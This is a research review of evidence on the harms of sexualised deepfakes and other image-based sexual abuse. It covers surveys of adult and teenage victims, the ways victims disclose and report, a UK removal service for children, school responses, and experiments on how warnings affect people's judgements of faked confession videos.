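The 3,189 respondents who had experienced any of the five kinds of abuse answered further questions about the experience they considered most significant. Of these respondents, 61.4 per cent chose at least one harm from a list. The most common was harm to mental health, which 33.4 per cent reported. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report it. They were also twice as likely to say that the perpetrator had abused them in other ways, and about one and a half times as likely to report damage to an intimate relationship. Among LGBTQ+ victims, 19.7 per cent said their physical health had suffered, compared with 11.7 per cent of other victims.

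All these figures cover IBSA as a whole. Of the adults surveyed, 22.6 per cent reported some form of IBSA and 2.2 per cent reported abuse involving a deepfake video, so only about one victim in ten reported the latter. Even those people may have been describing the harm from another kind of abuse, such as a former partner sharing an authentic image, if that had affected them more. The 2025 paper does not give the harms separately for each kind of abuse. It would be wrong to tell a deepfake victim that a third of people in her position suffer harm to their mental health, because the figure for deepfake victims could be higher or lower.

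A substantial minority described little or no harm. Annoyance and anger were the most common feelings overall, but some victims, more often men, said they were fine with what had happened or found it funny, sexy or flattering. The list of harms had no option for "none", so people who felt unharmed had to choose "other" and explain. In 74 per cent of the 274 explanations the researchers analysed, people reported no impact. One Dutch woman wrote that the man had kept the footage to himself and that she did not think this was a problem. An Australian man described "army boys who were having a laugh".

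Other people used the same box to describe harms missing from the list, most often a loss of trust in others, followed by fear and shame. One American woman said she had begun drinking more heavily to suppress the memory. The 61.4 per cent leaves out anyone who chose only "other" or declined to answer, so the remaining 38.6 per cent includes people with unlisted harms and people who preferred not to say, as well as unharmed people. About 6 per cent of all victims wrote that there had been no impact. The true share of unharmed victims is probably well inside the range of 6 to 38.6 per cent.

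The 2025 paper summarises an earlier survey in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, in which 38.9 per cent of 957 victims had neutral or positive feelings about their most significant experience. That figure describes feelings, not harms, so its closeness to 38.6 per cent is partly coincidence. More than half of the victims in the same survey reported harm to their health and relationships.

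Interviews are unlikely to reveal this variation, because someone who was not bothered by an edited photograph has little reason to give a 48-minute interview about it. A helpline worker or friend should therefore ask how the victim feels rather than assume she is devastated. Her feelings may also change. Several people who reported no impact said this was because nobody else had seen the images, but the person who made them could still share them.

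Part of the gender difference may arise because men are less willing to admit harm. One Mexican man said he had told nobody about the abuse "so as not to be seen as weak". If other men understated the harm for the same reason, the true difference would be smaller than the reported one. The researchers give another explanation, which could also be true. They say other people treat leaked images of men as a joke but shame women for theirs.

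### Whom victims told

The researchers grouped victims by their answers to one question about actions. They counted 38.8 per cent as having made a formal report, which could mean going to the police, contacting an online safety agency or asking a website or search engine to remove the content. A further 14.3 per cent had told someone, such as a friend or relative, without making a formal report. Another 30.9 per cent had told no one, and 15.9 per cent declined to answer.

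These figures are less certain than they look because some victims declined to answer. The paper's figure of 61.2 per cent who did not formally report counts everyone who declined as not having reported. Among those who answered, 46 per cent had made a formal report and 37 per cent had told no one. If everyone who declined had formally reported, the share of victims making a formal report would be almost 55 per cent.

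An earlier American survey by Ruvalcaba and Eaton (2019) had bleaker results, with 73 per cent of victims turning to nobody for help. It covered only the sharing of images without consent, while the later survey also covered threats, theft and secret filming. The wording of the questions probably mattered too, because people who have asked a website to delete a photograph may not think of this as turning to someone for help, but will tick it on a list of actions.

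Victims who had made a formal report gave these reasons, and could choose several.

| Reason for reporting | Share of those who reported |
|---|---|
| To have the images taken down | 36.3% |
| To have the perpetrator punished | 32.5% |
| To bring the perpetrator before the legal system | 27.3% |
| To get emotional support | 27.0% |
| To have the perpetrator identified | 24.3% |
| To get more information about their options | 23.5% |
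| To have their experience recognised | 20.1% |

Removal was the most common choice, but nearly two-thirds of these victims did not pick it. Some may have been dealing with a threat or with images that had never gone online. Others may have cared more about punishment or support. A service that only removes images would therefore not give many victims the help they wanted.

People who had taken no action often wrote that the abuse had happened long ago, when less help was available. Others believed they had no grounds to act because the perpetrator had not distributed anything. "Nothing was ever posted online, so I couldn't do anything," wrote a woman in the Netherlands. The same belief may deter deepfake victims who find images on somebody's phone, although creating them is now an offence in some places even if they aren't shared. Some people stayed silent out of shame or fear of seeming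 to overreact. A Danish woman worried that acting would lead more people to see the images.

### Whether the actions helped

The listed actions ranged from telling a trusted person to reporting to the authorities. For each one, more of the people who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful.

The most common action was confronting the perpetrator, which makes sense given that almost half of perpetrators were current or former partners. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about how well this worked: according to its results section, most people found it unhelpful, but according to its discussion, it helped about half the time. Neither version is a strong reason to recommend confrontation, which can be dangerous when the perpetrator is violent or controlling. Some victims described gentler approaches. One American man met the woman who had his images and pleaded with her to delete them, and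 others cut off contact or changed their social circles.

These discouraging ratings do not show that the actions had no effect. Victims in the worst situations are probably the most likely to take action, and they may still be distressed afterwards even if it did some good. The survey had no comparison group of similar victims who had done nothing. Respondents also rated the actions without being told what each was supposed to achieve. A victim might call a takedown request unhelpful even though the platform deleted the image within a day, because her former partner had already sent it to her family.

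Some of the experiences may also be decades old, because respondents were 46 on average and could describe anything since they turned 18. Some who answered "unhelpful" may have been rating the police in 1998 or a website in 2010. Many of the laws and removal procedures available to victims today did not exist then, so the survey is better evidence of how victims have fared over several decades than of how current services perform.

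Applying the results to deepfakes requires further caution. A victim of a deepfake may not know whom to confront, because a stranger can make one from a public photograph. The survey also did not measure the burden of having to prove that an image is fake. On the other hand, friends who know that the image is fake might be more sympathetic, because they have less reason to blame the victim for having posed. The 2023 survey shows that victims of IBSA have often been disappointed by the help they sought, which is a good reason to test each kind of help directly.

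### Women in public life

Between August and November 2025, Posetti and colleagues surveyed 641 women in 119 countries for UN Women. Their work put them in the public eye, and most were journalists, human rights defenders, activists or writers. Six per cent said they had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images or video. The rate was 9.7 per cent among writers and other public communicators, 8.4 per cent among human rights defenders and activists, and 4.5 per cent among journalists and media workers.

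The question did not specify sexual material, so a fabricated clip of a reporter taking a bribe would count, and so would a crudely edited photograph. The survey is one of the few to include reputational deepfakes, but it does not separate them from sexualised ones. In the same report, 12 per cent of women said someone had shared personal images of them without consent. That figure also includes images that are not intimate.

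The researchers distributed the questionnaire through organisations concerned with press freedom, human rights and gender equality, and relied on contacts and participants to pass it on ("snowballing"). Women who have suffered online abuse may be more likely to belong to such networks and to respond. The researchers state that the results can't be generalised, so comparing the 6 per cent with the 1.2 or 2.2 per cent from the ten-country survey doesn't show that women in public life face a greater risk. They may well do, but the two surveys asked different questions of very different samples, more than two years apart.

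Of the 626 women who answered a question about personal impacts, 12.8 per cent (about 80) said they had been diagnosed with or treated for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in connection with online violence, and 24.4 per cent said the same of anxiety or depression. The 12.8 per cent is not the rate of PTSD among deepfake victims, because online violence here also includes threats, hate campaigns, surveillance and the publication of private information. About 38 women in the sample reported deepfakes or manipulated images, so even if all of them had developed PTSD, more than half of the PTSD cases would have come from other kinds of abuse.

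The figure also leaves out women who had severe symptoms but no access to a psychologist who could diagnose them. A woman with PTSD from reporting on a war might find it hard to say how much the online abuse had contributed. The 626 may also include women who had faced no online violence. UN Women's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists*, which announced the survey's first results, put the share who had experienced it at about 70 per cent. If the other 30 per cent also answered the question, the PTSD rate among targeted women would be about 18 per cent.

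Forty-one per cent of the women said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19 per cent said they did so at work. Women who have not been targeted may also become more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a representative survey of 1,403 adults in the United Kingdom in which women were more likely than men to fear becoming the target of deepfake pornography, deepfake scams and other harmful deepfakes. The survey did not establish whether this fear had affected women's mental health.

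### Symptoms of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress

In all of these surveys, respondents reported harms by ticking items on a list. Someone who ticked "mental health" could have had two bad weeks or attempted suicide. A validated scale would give scores that researchers could compare between groups.

Searches of PubMed, the main database of medical research, and of a large archive of preprints found no survey that had done this with adult deepfake victims, and none that compared their symptoms with those of people whose authentic images had been shared. Such work may exist elsewhere or be under way. For now, we have no figures on the anxiety and depression that Flynn and colleagues heard about in interviews.

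The closest evidence comes from studies of abuse with authentic images. Ruvalcaba and Eaton found that American women whose images someone had shared had lower psychological well-being than other women, but found no such difference among men. Gassó and colleagues, in a study summarised in the 2025 paper, found that female victims were more than twice as likely as other women to show depression or anxiety. Unlike Ruvalcaba and Eaton, they also found a difference among men. Male victims were over five times as likely as other men to have a high level of psychological symptoms overall, but did not differ on depression or anxiety specifically.

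Both studies compared victims with non-victims, so they can't show that the abuse caused the symptoms. Other abuse by the same person may be responsible, as it may be for Stella's depression in the Australian interviews. Depression could also come first, if it makes people more vulnerable to partners who later abuse them. Researchers would need to measure other violence in victims' lives and, ideally, follow a large group of people from before any of them became victims. The ten-country survey did neither, because it was already long.

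That survey could still provide a rough first comparison between the harms reported by people who described only a fabricated image and those reported by people who described only the sharing of an authentic one. Around 1,300 respondents said someone had created an altered sexual image of them, and the questionnaire recorded which acts each victim's most significant experience had involved. The answers would still be items ticked on a list, and many of the fabricated images would predate AI, but the comparison would require no new interviews with victims.

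## Children and teenagers: surveys, disclosure and the response of schools

The surveys described so far included only adults. Teenagers report more recent events, and some sit in class every day with the person who made the image. Teenagers also rely on parents and teachers for help that an adult could arrange alone.

### An Australian survey of 16- to 18-year-olds

Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 through an online panel in March and April 2026 for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*. They set quotas for age, sex and place of residence, and weighted the answers to match the Australian population. About one in 20 of the 39,196 invitations led to a usable response, so the sample could match the population on age and region but still differ in other ways, such as how much time people spend online.

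The researchers asked about two kinds of abuse before the age of 18. Among respondents, 6.4 per cent said someone had shared sexual images of them without their consent, and 11.3 per cent said an adult had asked them online to talk about sex or send sexual images. At least one of the two had happened to 288 people (14.9 per cent after weighting). Girls reported both more often than boys.

The researchers then asked these people whether any of the incidents had involved AI. Among those whose images someone had shared, 26.0 per cent said yes, compared with 8.6 per cent of those an adult had solicited.

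The 26.0 per cent figure is based on a small group. The report does not give the group's size, but 6.4 per cent of 1,894 is about 120 people, so about 31 must have said that AI was involved. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in who was sampled, is 17 to 35 per cent. The rate was 37.5 per cent among boys (about 18 of 48) and 19.7 per cent among girls (about 13 of 68).

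Cubitt and colleagues conclude that abuse involving AI "disproportionately targeted boys", but this overstates the difference in image sharing. Boys whose images had been shared were more likely than girls to say AI was involved, but fewer boys had had images shared. Of all those surveyed, about 1.9 per cent of boys and 1.5 per cent of girls reported image sharing involving AI, a gap of around five people. The gap is wider when solicitation is included (2.8 per cent of boys and 1.7 per cent of girls).

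"Involving AI" also covers more than sexualised deepfakes. The researchers told respondents that it could include changing a voice or using a chatbot, so a boy could say yes if an extortionist had used AI to write threats about a real photograph. But the survey would not count a girl whose classmate had made a deepfake and kept it on his phone, because the question was about sharing. The researchers also counted everyone who was unsure as a "no".

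### Why estimates range from 2 to 36 per cent

Across the whole Australian sample, about 1.7 per cent reported image sharing that involved AI. American surveys have produced much higher figures. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Six per cent said that, as far as they knew, someone had created deepfake nudes of them. The rate was also 6 per cent among the 724 respondents under 18.

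Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, published in PLOS One, surveyed 557 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and obtained a figure six times as high. Of these teenagers, 36.3 per cent said someone had created a non-consensual image of them, and 33.2 per cent said someone had shared one.

UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes*, published in September 2026, draws on surveys of about 21,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries. According to The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse*, an estimated 1.1 million children said someone had used AI to produce sexual imagery of them. The estimate covers only the nine countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025, including Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Serbia, because the earlier round had no questions about AI. Because it is a number of children and not a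 rate, populous countries contribute most of it, and it cannot be compared directly with percentages from Australia or the United States.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, found that almost a quarter of teenagers had seen AI-generated explicit material showing themselves or someone they knew. One image sent around a year group could account for dozens of these answers.

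| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubitt and colleagues | 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 | Sharing of sexual images without consent, with AI involved in some way | About 1.7% |
| Thorn | 724 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Creation of a deepfake nude of the respondent | 6% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Creation of a non-consensual AI sexualised image of the respondent | 36.3% |
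| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Seeing AI-generated explicit material of oneself or an acquaintance | Almost 25% |

Some of these differences arise because the surveys counted different events. But Thorn and Steel both asked American teenagers about the creation of images, so this doesn't explain the gap between them. Wording may explain part of it. Thorn described deepfake nudes as "realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person", while Steel's term, "sexualized image", could suggest something broader, such as a classmate shown in a bikini she never wore. The tools also became easier to find after Thorn's survey.

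The samples may differ too. In Steel's sample, 55.3 per cent said they had created at least one image with software that digitally removes clothing, while only 2 per cent of Thorn's respondents said they had made a deepfake nude of somebody else. The questions differ, because Steel also asked about consensual images, but the gap is very large. A sample can match the census on age, sex and region and still greatly overrepresent teenagers who experiment with AI.

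Careless answers alone are unlikely to explain the difference. If the true rate were 6 per cent, about two-thirds of the respondents would have had to answer yes or no at random to produce 36 per cent. Steel's result should still be treated with caution, because his figure for the sharing of AI images alone is about five times the Australian figure for the sharing of sexual images of any kind, authentic or fabricated. Australian and American teenagers may differ, but probably not by that much. Until another survey finds something similar, a school or service planning for demand would do better to start from Thorn's 6 per cent.

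Like the adult surveys, all of these surveys miss victims who do not know an image exists. The American surveys also required a parent's consent, according to Thorn and to *Prevalence of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents* (2025), a summary of Steel's project. Teenagers hiding something from their parents may be less likely to take part, or to answer frankly if they do.

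### Whom young victims told

In the Australian survey, 188 of the 288 victims had told a person or an AI system what had happened. Of these, 65.7 per cent had told friends and 43.3 per cent parents. More had told an AI system (18.7 per cent) than an authority (13.2 per cent), a category that included teachers, doctors, counsellors, the police, helplines and reporting websites.

These percentages represent about 35 and 25 people, and their confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to say that teenagers told AI systems about as often as they told authorities. The results also cover abuse other than deepfakes, including solicitation by adults, which was more common than image sharing. Only about one victim in seven said AI had played any part in the abuse.

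Cubitt and colleagues also report that only 18.9 per cent of those who told an AI system had told a person as well, which would mean that about 28 teenagers told only an AI. Other figures in the report contradict this. It gives 65.7 per cent as the share of victims who told anyone or anything and 64.6 per cent as the share who told at least one person, which leaves about three who told only an AI. Among boys, who told an AI more often than girls did, both shares are 62.5 per cent, which leaves none.

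The researchers may have reversed the percentage. About 186 victims had told a person, and 35 is almost exactly 18.9 per cent of 186, so the figure could be the share of those victims who also told an AI. However, according to the report's conclusion, more than two in five victims told no human, which fits the original claim. The survey is poor evidence that chatbots are replacing people as confidants, because on one reading almost every teenager who told a chatbot also told someone they knew.

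The results for girls and boys have a similar problem. According to the report, girls were much more likely than boys to tell parents (61.3 per cent against 33.7) and much less likely to tell friends (44.8 per cent against 76.6). But about two-thirds of those who disclosed were girls, so these rates imply that about 55 per cent overall told friends, well below the published 65.7 per cent. Swapping the two figures for girls brings both overall results close to the published ones. If that is the right correction, most girls told friends too.

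Young people in this age group nevertheless use general chatbots for advice. At least once a week, about 22 per cent of all respondents asked an AI system for counselling on personal problems, and about 12 per cent told one about hurtful experiences. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), an annual survey of 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17, also found that many young people turn to AI chatbots and companions for support or advice. Preteens were less likely than in past years to disclose an online sexual experience or get support in person, often because they feared shame and judgement.

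The Australian researchers did not ask what the chatbots replied. These were ordinary chatbots rather than the ones some services have built for victims. A useful reply would tell the victim that she is not to blame, explain how to get the image removed, and encourage her to tell an adult she trusts. A reply that offered only sympathy could make her feel better while the image continued to spread. Researchers would need to read the conversations, or at least conduct follow-up interviews, to learn whether telling a chatbot delays other disclosures or prepares a teenager to make them.

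Thorn's deepfake survey is more specific because it covers what victims did about the deepfake, but it included only 82 victims. Of the 45 aged 13 to 17, 48 per cent told a parent or another trusted relative, 37 per cent told friends they knew offline, 34 per cent reported the person to their school and 30 per cent went to the police. Thorn's headline figure, that 84 per cent of the 82 victims "sought support", is misleading because it counts blocking the perpetrator, which gives a victim a little protection but no support.

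Across the whole age range, 62 per cent of young people who had not been targeted thought they would tell a parent if they were, and 53 per cent thought they would go to the police. Only 34 per cent of victims had told a parent, and 21 per cent had gone to the police. A child who promises to tell a parent may therefore not do so.

Reporting is probably much rarer in the countries UNICEF studied. The Next Web puts the share of cases reported to the police or a support service at less than 1 per cent. That figure covers all forms of online sexual abuse, including exposure to unwanted sexual material, which few people anywhere would report.

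### What is known about harm to minors

There is little direct evidence on how sexualised deepfakes affect children. Cubitt and colleagues asked about events and disclosure, not symptoms. Thorn asked all its respondents whether deepfake nudes harm the person shown, and 84 per cent said yes. They most often mentioned emotional effects, damage to reputation and people believing the images. A 15-year-old girl wrote that "even though it's not real, they have no way to prove that". Adult victims also describe this burden of proving that an image is fake. A 16-year-old girl disagreed, saying that the panic ends once everyone knows the image is fake. Most respondents had never been targeted, so this is evidence of how teenagers might treat a victim rather than of how victims feel.

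Other findings on harm have to come from research on wider forms of abuse, which is also limited. The 12 studies that Hellevik and colleagues reviewed cannot be used to estimate the rate of depression or self-harm among children depicted in deepfakes.

Jones et al. (2026), in *Adolescent Responses to Coercive Requests for Sexual Images*, surveyed young adults in the United States who had been pressured for sexual images as adolescents. Those who had sent images had worse mental health than those who had not, and their odds of having told anyone were about 31 per cent lower. A child targeted by a deepfake has not sent an image, which may make it easier to tell a parent, provided the parent believes the image is fake.

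UNICEF's study found that children who had experienced online sexual abuse were around four times as likely as their peers to report suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to The Next Web. This finding is not specific to deepfakes, and the abuse may not have been the cause.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of possible harms by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), points out that offenders use AI to make new images of known victims of child abuse, even after those children have reached safety. Fabricated images also let extortionists threaten more children. The review cites an analysis of financial sextortion reports in which 11 per cent of the reports with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images of the child.

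### A removal service for under-18s

In the United Kingdom, anyone under 18 can use Report Remove to try to get a sexual image of themselves taken off the internet. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, launched it in June 2021 with Childline, the counselling service of the children's charity NSPCC.

According to IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, a child signs in to a Childline account and submits a link or up to 50 images and videos, without having to give a name. An IWF analyst then assesses the material. If it meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, the IWF asks for any copies online to be removed and gives internet companies a hash so that they can block further uploads. Childline tells the child the result and offers counselling by chat, email or phone, according to NSPCC guidance.

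A child can use the service before an image appears anywhere, which is useful when someone is threatening to post it. The IWF also acts on fabricated images that meet the legal definition, so the child doesn't have to prove that an image is fake before getting help. Few adult victims can get help from employers or relatives without such proof.

The service received 1,894 reports in 2025, 66 per cent more than in 2024. The IWF took action on 1,175 of them.

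| | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was faked | 397 | 420 |
| Of these, reports with imagery that met the legal threshold | 221 | 268 |

IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records about 33 reports of faked imagery a month in 2025 and 70 a month in the first half of 2026. The children described the images as faked, which includes images edited without AI. Analysts confirmed that the images were illegal but did not confirm how they were made.

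The abuse may well be growing, but the figures can't show how fast. Children have only been able to mark an image as faked since 2025. The IWF has also promoted the service through police forces and schools, and thinks this probably contributed to the rise in reports in 2025. IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* links one campaign to a 77 per cent rise in reports. Part of the increase may be because more victims know where to go.

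Boys use the service most, and they appeared in 79 per cent of the images the IWF acted on in 2025. One reason is sextortion, signs of which appeared in about a third of the reports that led to action. Almost all of those reports came from boys. By October 2026, sextortion reports had already passed the 2025 total, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Yet the IWF's analysts see far more girls in the material they find through public reports and their own searches. Girls may be less willing to report images of themselves, or may not know that the images exist.

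All these figures measure what the service did, and the IWF's analysis does not cover how long removal took, how often copies reappeared, or whether children felt safer a few months later. Removal also depends on whether an image meets a legal threshold. In 2025, 176 of the reports with suspected faked imagery did not lead to action. Some of those images may have been humiliating but not illegal, and for the children depicted, Childline's counselling may be more useful than the removal service.

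### What schools do

By early 2024, journalists had documented sexualised deepfakes of pupils at ten or more American schools. The makers were boys and the victims were girls, some as young as 12. By contrast, many of the victims recorded by the surveys and the British removal service are boys. The likely reason for the difference is that classmates and teachers notice an image passed around a year group, while a boy being blackmailed by a stranger may deal with it alone. Schools that plan only for images shared among pupils will overlook these boys.

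In a poll by Teacher Tapp, a survey app for teachers, 23 per cent of secondary teachers knew of a pupil who had created a sexual image or video of another, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*. Twelve per cent said pupils had targeted a member of staff. Many teachers at one school could be describing the same incident, so these figures don't measure how many people have been victims.

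Many schools seem to have been unprepared. In a survey of American pupils and teachers by the digital rights group CDT (2024), very few teachers said their schools had policies to prevent the spread of authentic or deepfake intimate images. Most schools acted only after an incident. Girls and LGBTQ+ pupils were less confident than other pupils that their school could cope. In another survey, reported in Education Week's *Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI ‘Deepfakes’* (2024), more than half of staff said their training on deepfakes was poor or non-existent, and only 7 per cent called it good. Both surveys are two years old, and schools may have improved since.

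*Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*, a study of teachers and teenagers, found that some teachers did not recognise a fabricated nude as sexual abuse in the way they would an authentic one, so their responses and support for pupils were inconsistent.

Wei, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this*, interviewed 17 American middle and high school teachers in July and August 2024. They recruited 12 through an online research platform and five through personal contacts. None of the teachers knew of a case at their own school, though one suspected it was already happening, and most expected the problem to grow. The teachers suggested better ways for pupils to report incidents, more teaching about consent and updated technology policies. They disagreed about how to punish pupils who make such images, and many stressed that children may not understand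 the consequences of what they do.

The interviews show what teachers would find workable, but not what helps a victim, because nobody interviewed had supported one through such an incident. The teachers also said that pupils may stay silent because they fear being labelled informers, according to *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI. A written policy would not remove this obstacle, but a school could reduce it by letting pupils report anonymously and by not revealing who came forward.

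Wei and colleagues also describe how some of the American schools handled real cases. Many suspended or expelled the makers. At one school, officials delayed telling the police because they were unsure whether their duty to report abuse covered synthetic images. Elsewhere, a superintendent said the school's "hands were tied" because the images had not been made on school grounds, and that the case was a matter for the families and the police. Victims in such cases still share corridors with the boys who made the images and others who have seen them. Wherever the images were made, a school can change timetables, stop pupils passing them on and name one member of staff for the victim to talk to.

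A faster response helped pupils in one British case. A criminal gang took photographs of pupils from a school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of them, and demanded money from the school to keep the images offline. IWF's *New guidance for parents and carers* reports that the charity acted quickly to help block the images from being uploaded. Early contact with a specialist organisation gave the pupils some protection that the school could not have provided alone. The account does not say how the pupils felt or what the school told them. The case was also easier than most in one respect, because the perpetrators were outsiders and the school did not have to discipline a classmate or keep one apart from the victims.

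Schools should probably look for other victims once they find one. In the Australian survey, about 40 per cent of respondents who had a friend who had experienced online sexual abuse had experienced it themselves, compared with 15 per cent of all respondents. The difference may arise only because victims are more likely to hear about their friends' experiences, but discreetly checking on a victim's friends takes little effort.

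None of these studies tested whether a school's response helped the pupils depicted. They record what teachers know, which policies exist and what schools did after an incident, so they don't show whether expulsion works better than mediation or whether a lesson on consent reduces later abuse. A fair test could compare schools that introduce a written procedure this year with similar schools that introduce it next year. Some months after each incident, researchers would ask the victims whether they were still attending school, whether the images had resurfaced and whether they would report again.

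## Experiments on how others judge a person shown in a deepfake

A victim's recovery depends partly on how other people react. Ruth may lose her job if her manager believes the video, or keep it but dread going to work if he knows the video is fake but thinks she invited trouble by posting photographs. *The Role of Rape Myth Acceptance, Situational Context, and Gender* (Adair and Senn, 2026) reports that people often blame victims of IBSA, and the Australian interviewees also expected not to be believed. To study these reactions, researchers randomly assign people to see different images, warnings or corrections, then compare how each group judges the person shown.

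### Blame and sympathy when viewers know the image is fake

Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia for *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*. Each participant saw one of six nude images, each showing a woman or man who appeared to be Black, East Asian or white. A graphic designer had made the images with AI and photo-editing software, and none showed a real person. The three women had identical bodies apart from skin tone, as did the three men.

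The researchers told participants that the image was AI-generated and asked them to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photograph from the person's social media page, "undressed" it with an app and shared the result on the same platform. Because participants knew the image was fake, the experiment tested blame and sympathy, not whether people would believe the image was real.

Participants then rated how much the person shown was to blame, how responsible the perpetrator was and how much harm the person shown would suffer. They rated creating and sharing the image separately, which produced six scores from 1 to 5. One blame item was that someone who objected to a deepfake had been wrong to pose for the photograph used to make it. Answers to the three harm items were only moderately consistent, so the harm scores are less precise than the blame scores.

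On average, participants recognised the harm (scoring it just over 4 out of 5) and put little blame on the victim (about 2.4). But blame scores varied widely, so if a victim tells several colleagues, one of them may well hold her partly responsible.

Several of the predictions the researchers registered before collecting data proved wrong. They expected participants to blame women more than men, and Black victims more than others, but found neither difference. Participants thought women suffered more than men, both from the deepfake being created (4.17 against 4.04) and from it being shared (4.22 against 4.07). These gaps are small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. The paper attributes 2 per cent of the variation in harm scores to the victim's gender, but its test statistics imply just under 1 per cent.

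The participant's own gender mattered more. Men rated the harm from creating a deepfake at 3.98 and women rated it at 4.23, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Men also held perpetrators slightly less responsible. The researchers report that men and women blamed victims equally, but this is doubtful for the sharing of a deepfake. The published averages for blame are 2.61 for men and 2.34 for women, a gap that should easily be statistically significant in a sample of this size, so either the averages or the test must contain an error.

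Americans blamed victims more than British and Australian participants did, and saw less harm.

| Average score (1 to 5) | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame of the victim for creation | 2.58 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| Blame of the victim for sharing | 2.71 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Harm to the victim from creation | 3.96 | 4.17 | 4.19 |
| Harm to the victim from sharing | 4.00 | 4.23 | 4.22 |

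The researchers suggest that American conservatism or weaker laws may explain this, but they tested neither. American participants also thought the Black woman suffered less from the creation of the image (3.78) than the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). The researchers had predicted this difference, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, they found no such difference for sharing the image, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

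All these participants judged a fabricated image. No comparison group judged an authentic one, so the experiment can't show whether people have more sympathy for a victim who never posed.

### How the target and the use of the image affect judgements

For *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in the same three countries, using short scenarios whose details varied. Respondents strongly condemned sexualised deepfakes, although few knew much about the technology. They found deepfakes more unacceptable when they showed an intimate partner rather than a celebrity, and when they were meant for distribution rather than only for personal use.

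Both distinctions could affect the support a victim receives. People already tell public figures to expect this abuse. Friends of the woman on Reddit whose partner had secretly made images of her might take her distress less seriously because he had not shared them.

People can also condemn the making of an image without supporting the person it harms. A colleague, for example, might still avoid the woman in it. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* reports that, in reactions to real images, women were far more likely than men to feel empathy for the person depicted and disgust towards the creator.

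Jacques (2025) reports in *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes* that about a quarter of 1,700 people surveyed in England and Wales accepted or felt neutral about creating, viewing, sharing or selling a sexual deepfake of someone who had not consented. Because this includes people who felt neutral, fewer than a quarter actively approved.

### Whether a warning stops people relying on a fake

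Participants in the experiment by Eaton and colleagues knew from the start that the image was fake. Ruth's manager, however, received a file with no explanation and may not accept one later.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how much a warning helps when a deepfake shows someone confessing. They made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before. In one, a fictional local official appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Before watching, some participants read a warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake, some read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and some got no warning. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

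Participants rated Carter's guilt from -3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, which had 275 participants, the average was -0.29 in the control group and 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, a difference of 2.43 points. Among those who also received a specific warning, the average was 0.62, still 0.91 points above the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 per cent of the effect.

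The third experiment used a different video, in which a vegan influencer appears to confess to eating meat. The table shows how many participants in the second and third experiments judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe confession, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe confession, authentic | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
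| Meat-eating confession, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Meat-eating confession, authentic | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

Disbelief in the warning explains only part of this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, 15 of 30 did the same with the influencer. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information people know to be false still affects their judgement.

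Participants in the first experiment also made a judgment similar to an employer's when they rated how suitable Carter was for a public position, such as one in a tax office. Higher scores meant he was less suitable. People who had been warned about the deepfake gave him 1.45, compared with 0.13 in the control group.

These results may exaggerate the problem for real victims. Carter was fictional and participants knew almost nothing else about him, so some may have treated the video as part of the story they were asked to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out. The average of 0.62 lies between "impossible to say" and "maybe yes", which is closer to suspicion than conviction. The groups in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people each, so the size of the remaining effect is uncertain.

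A larger study had a similar result. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman saying she had seen a local politician driving the car. A specific warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who received it still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

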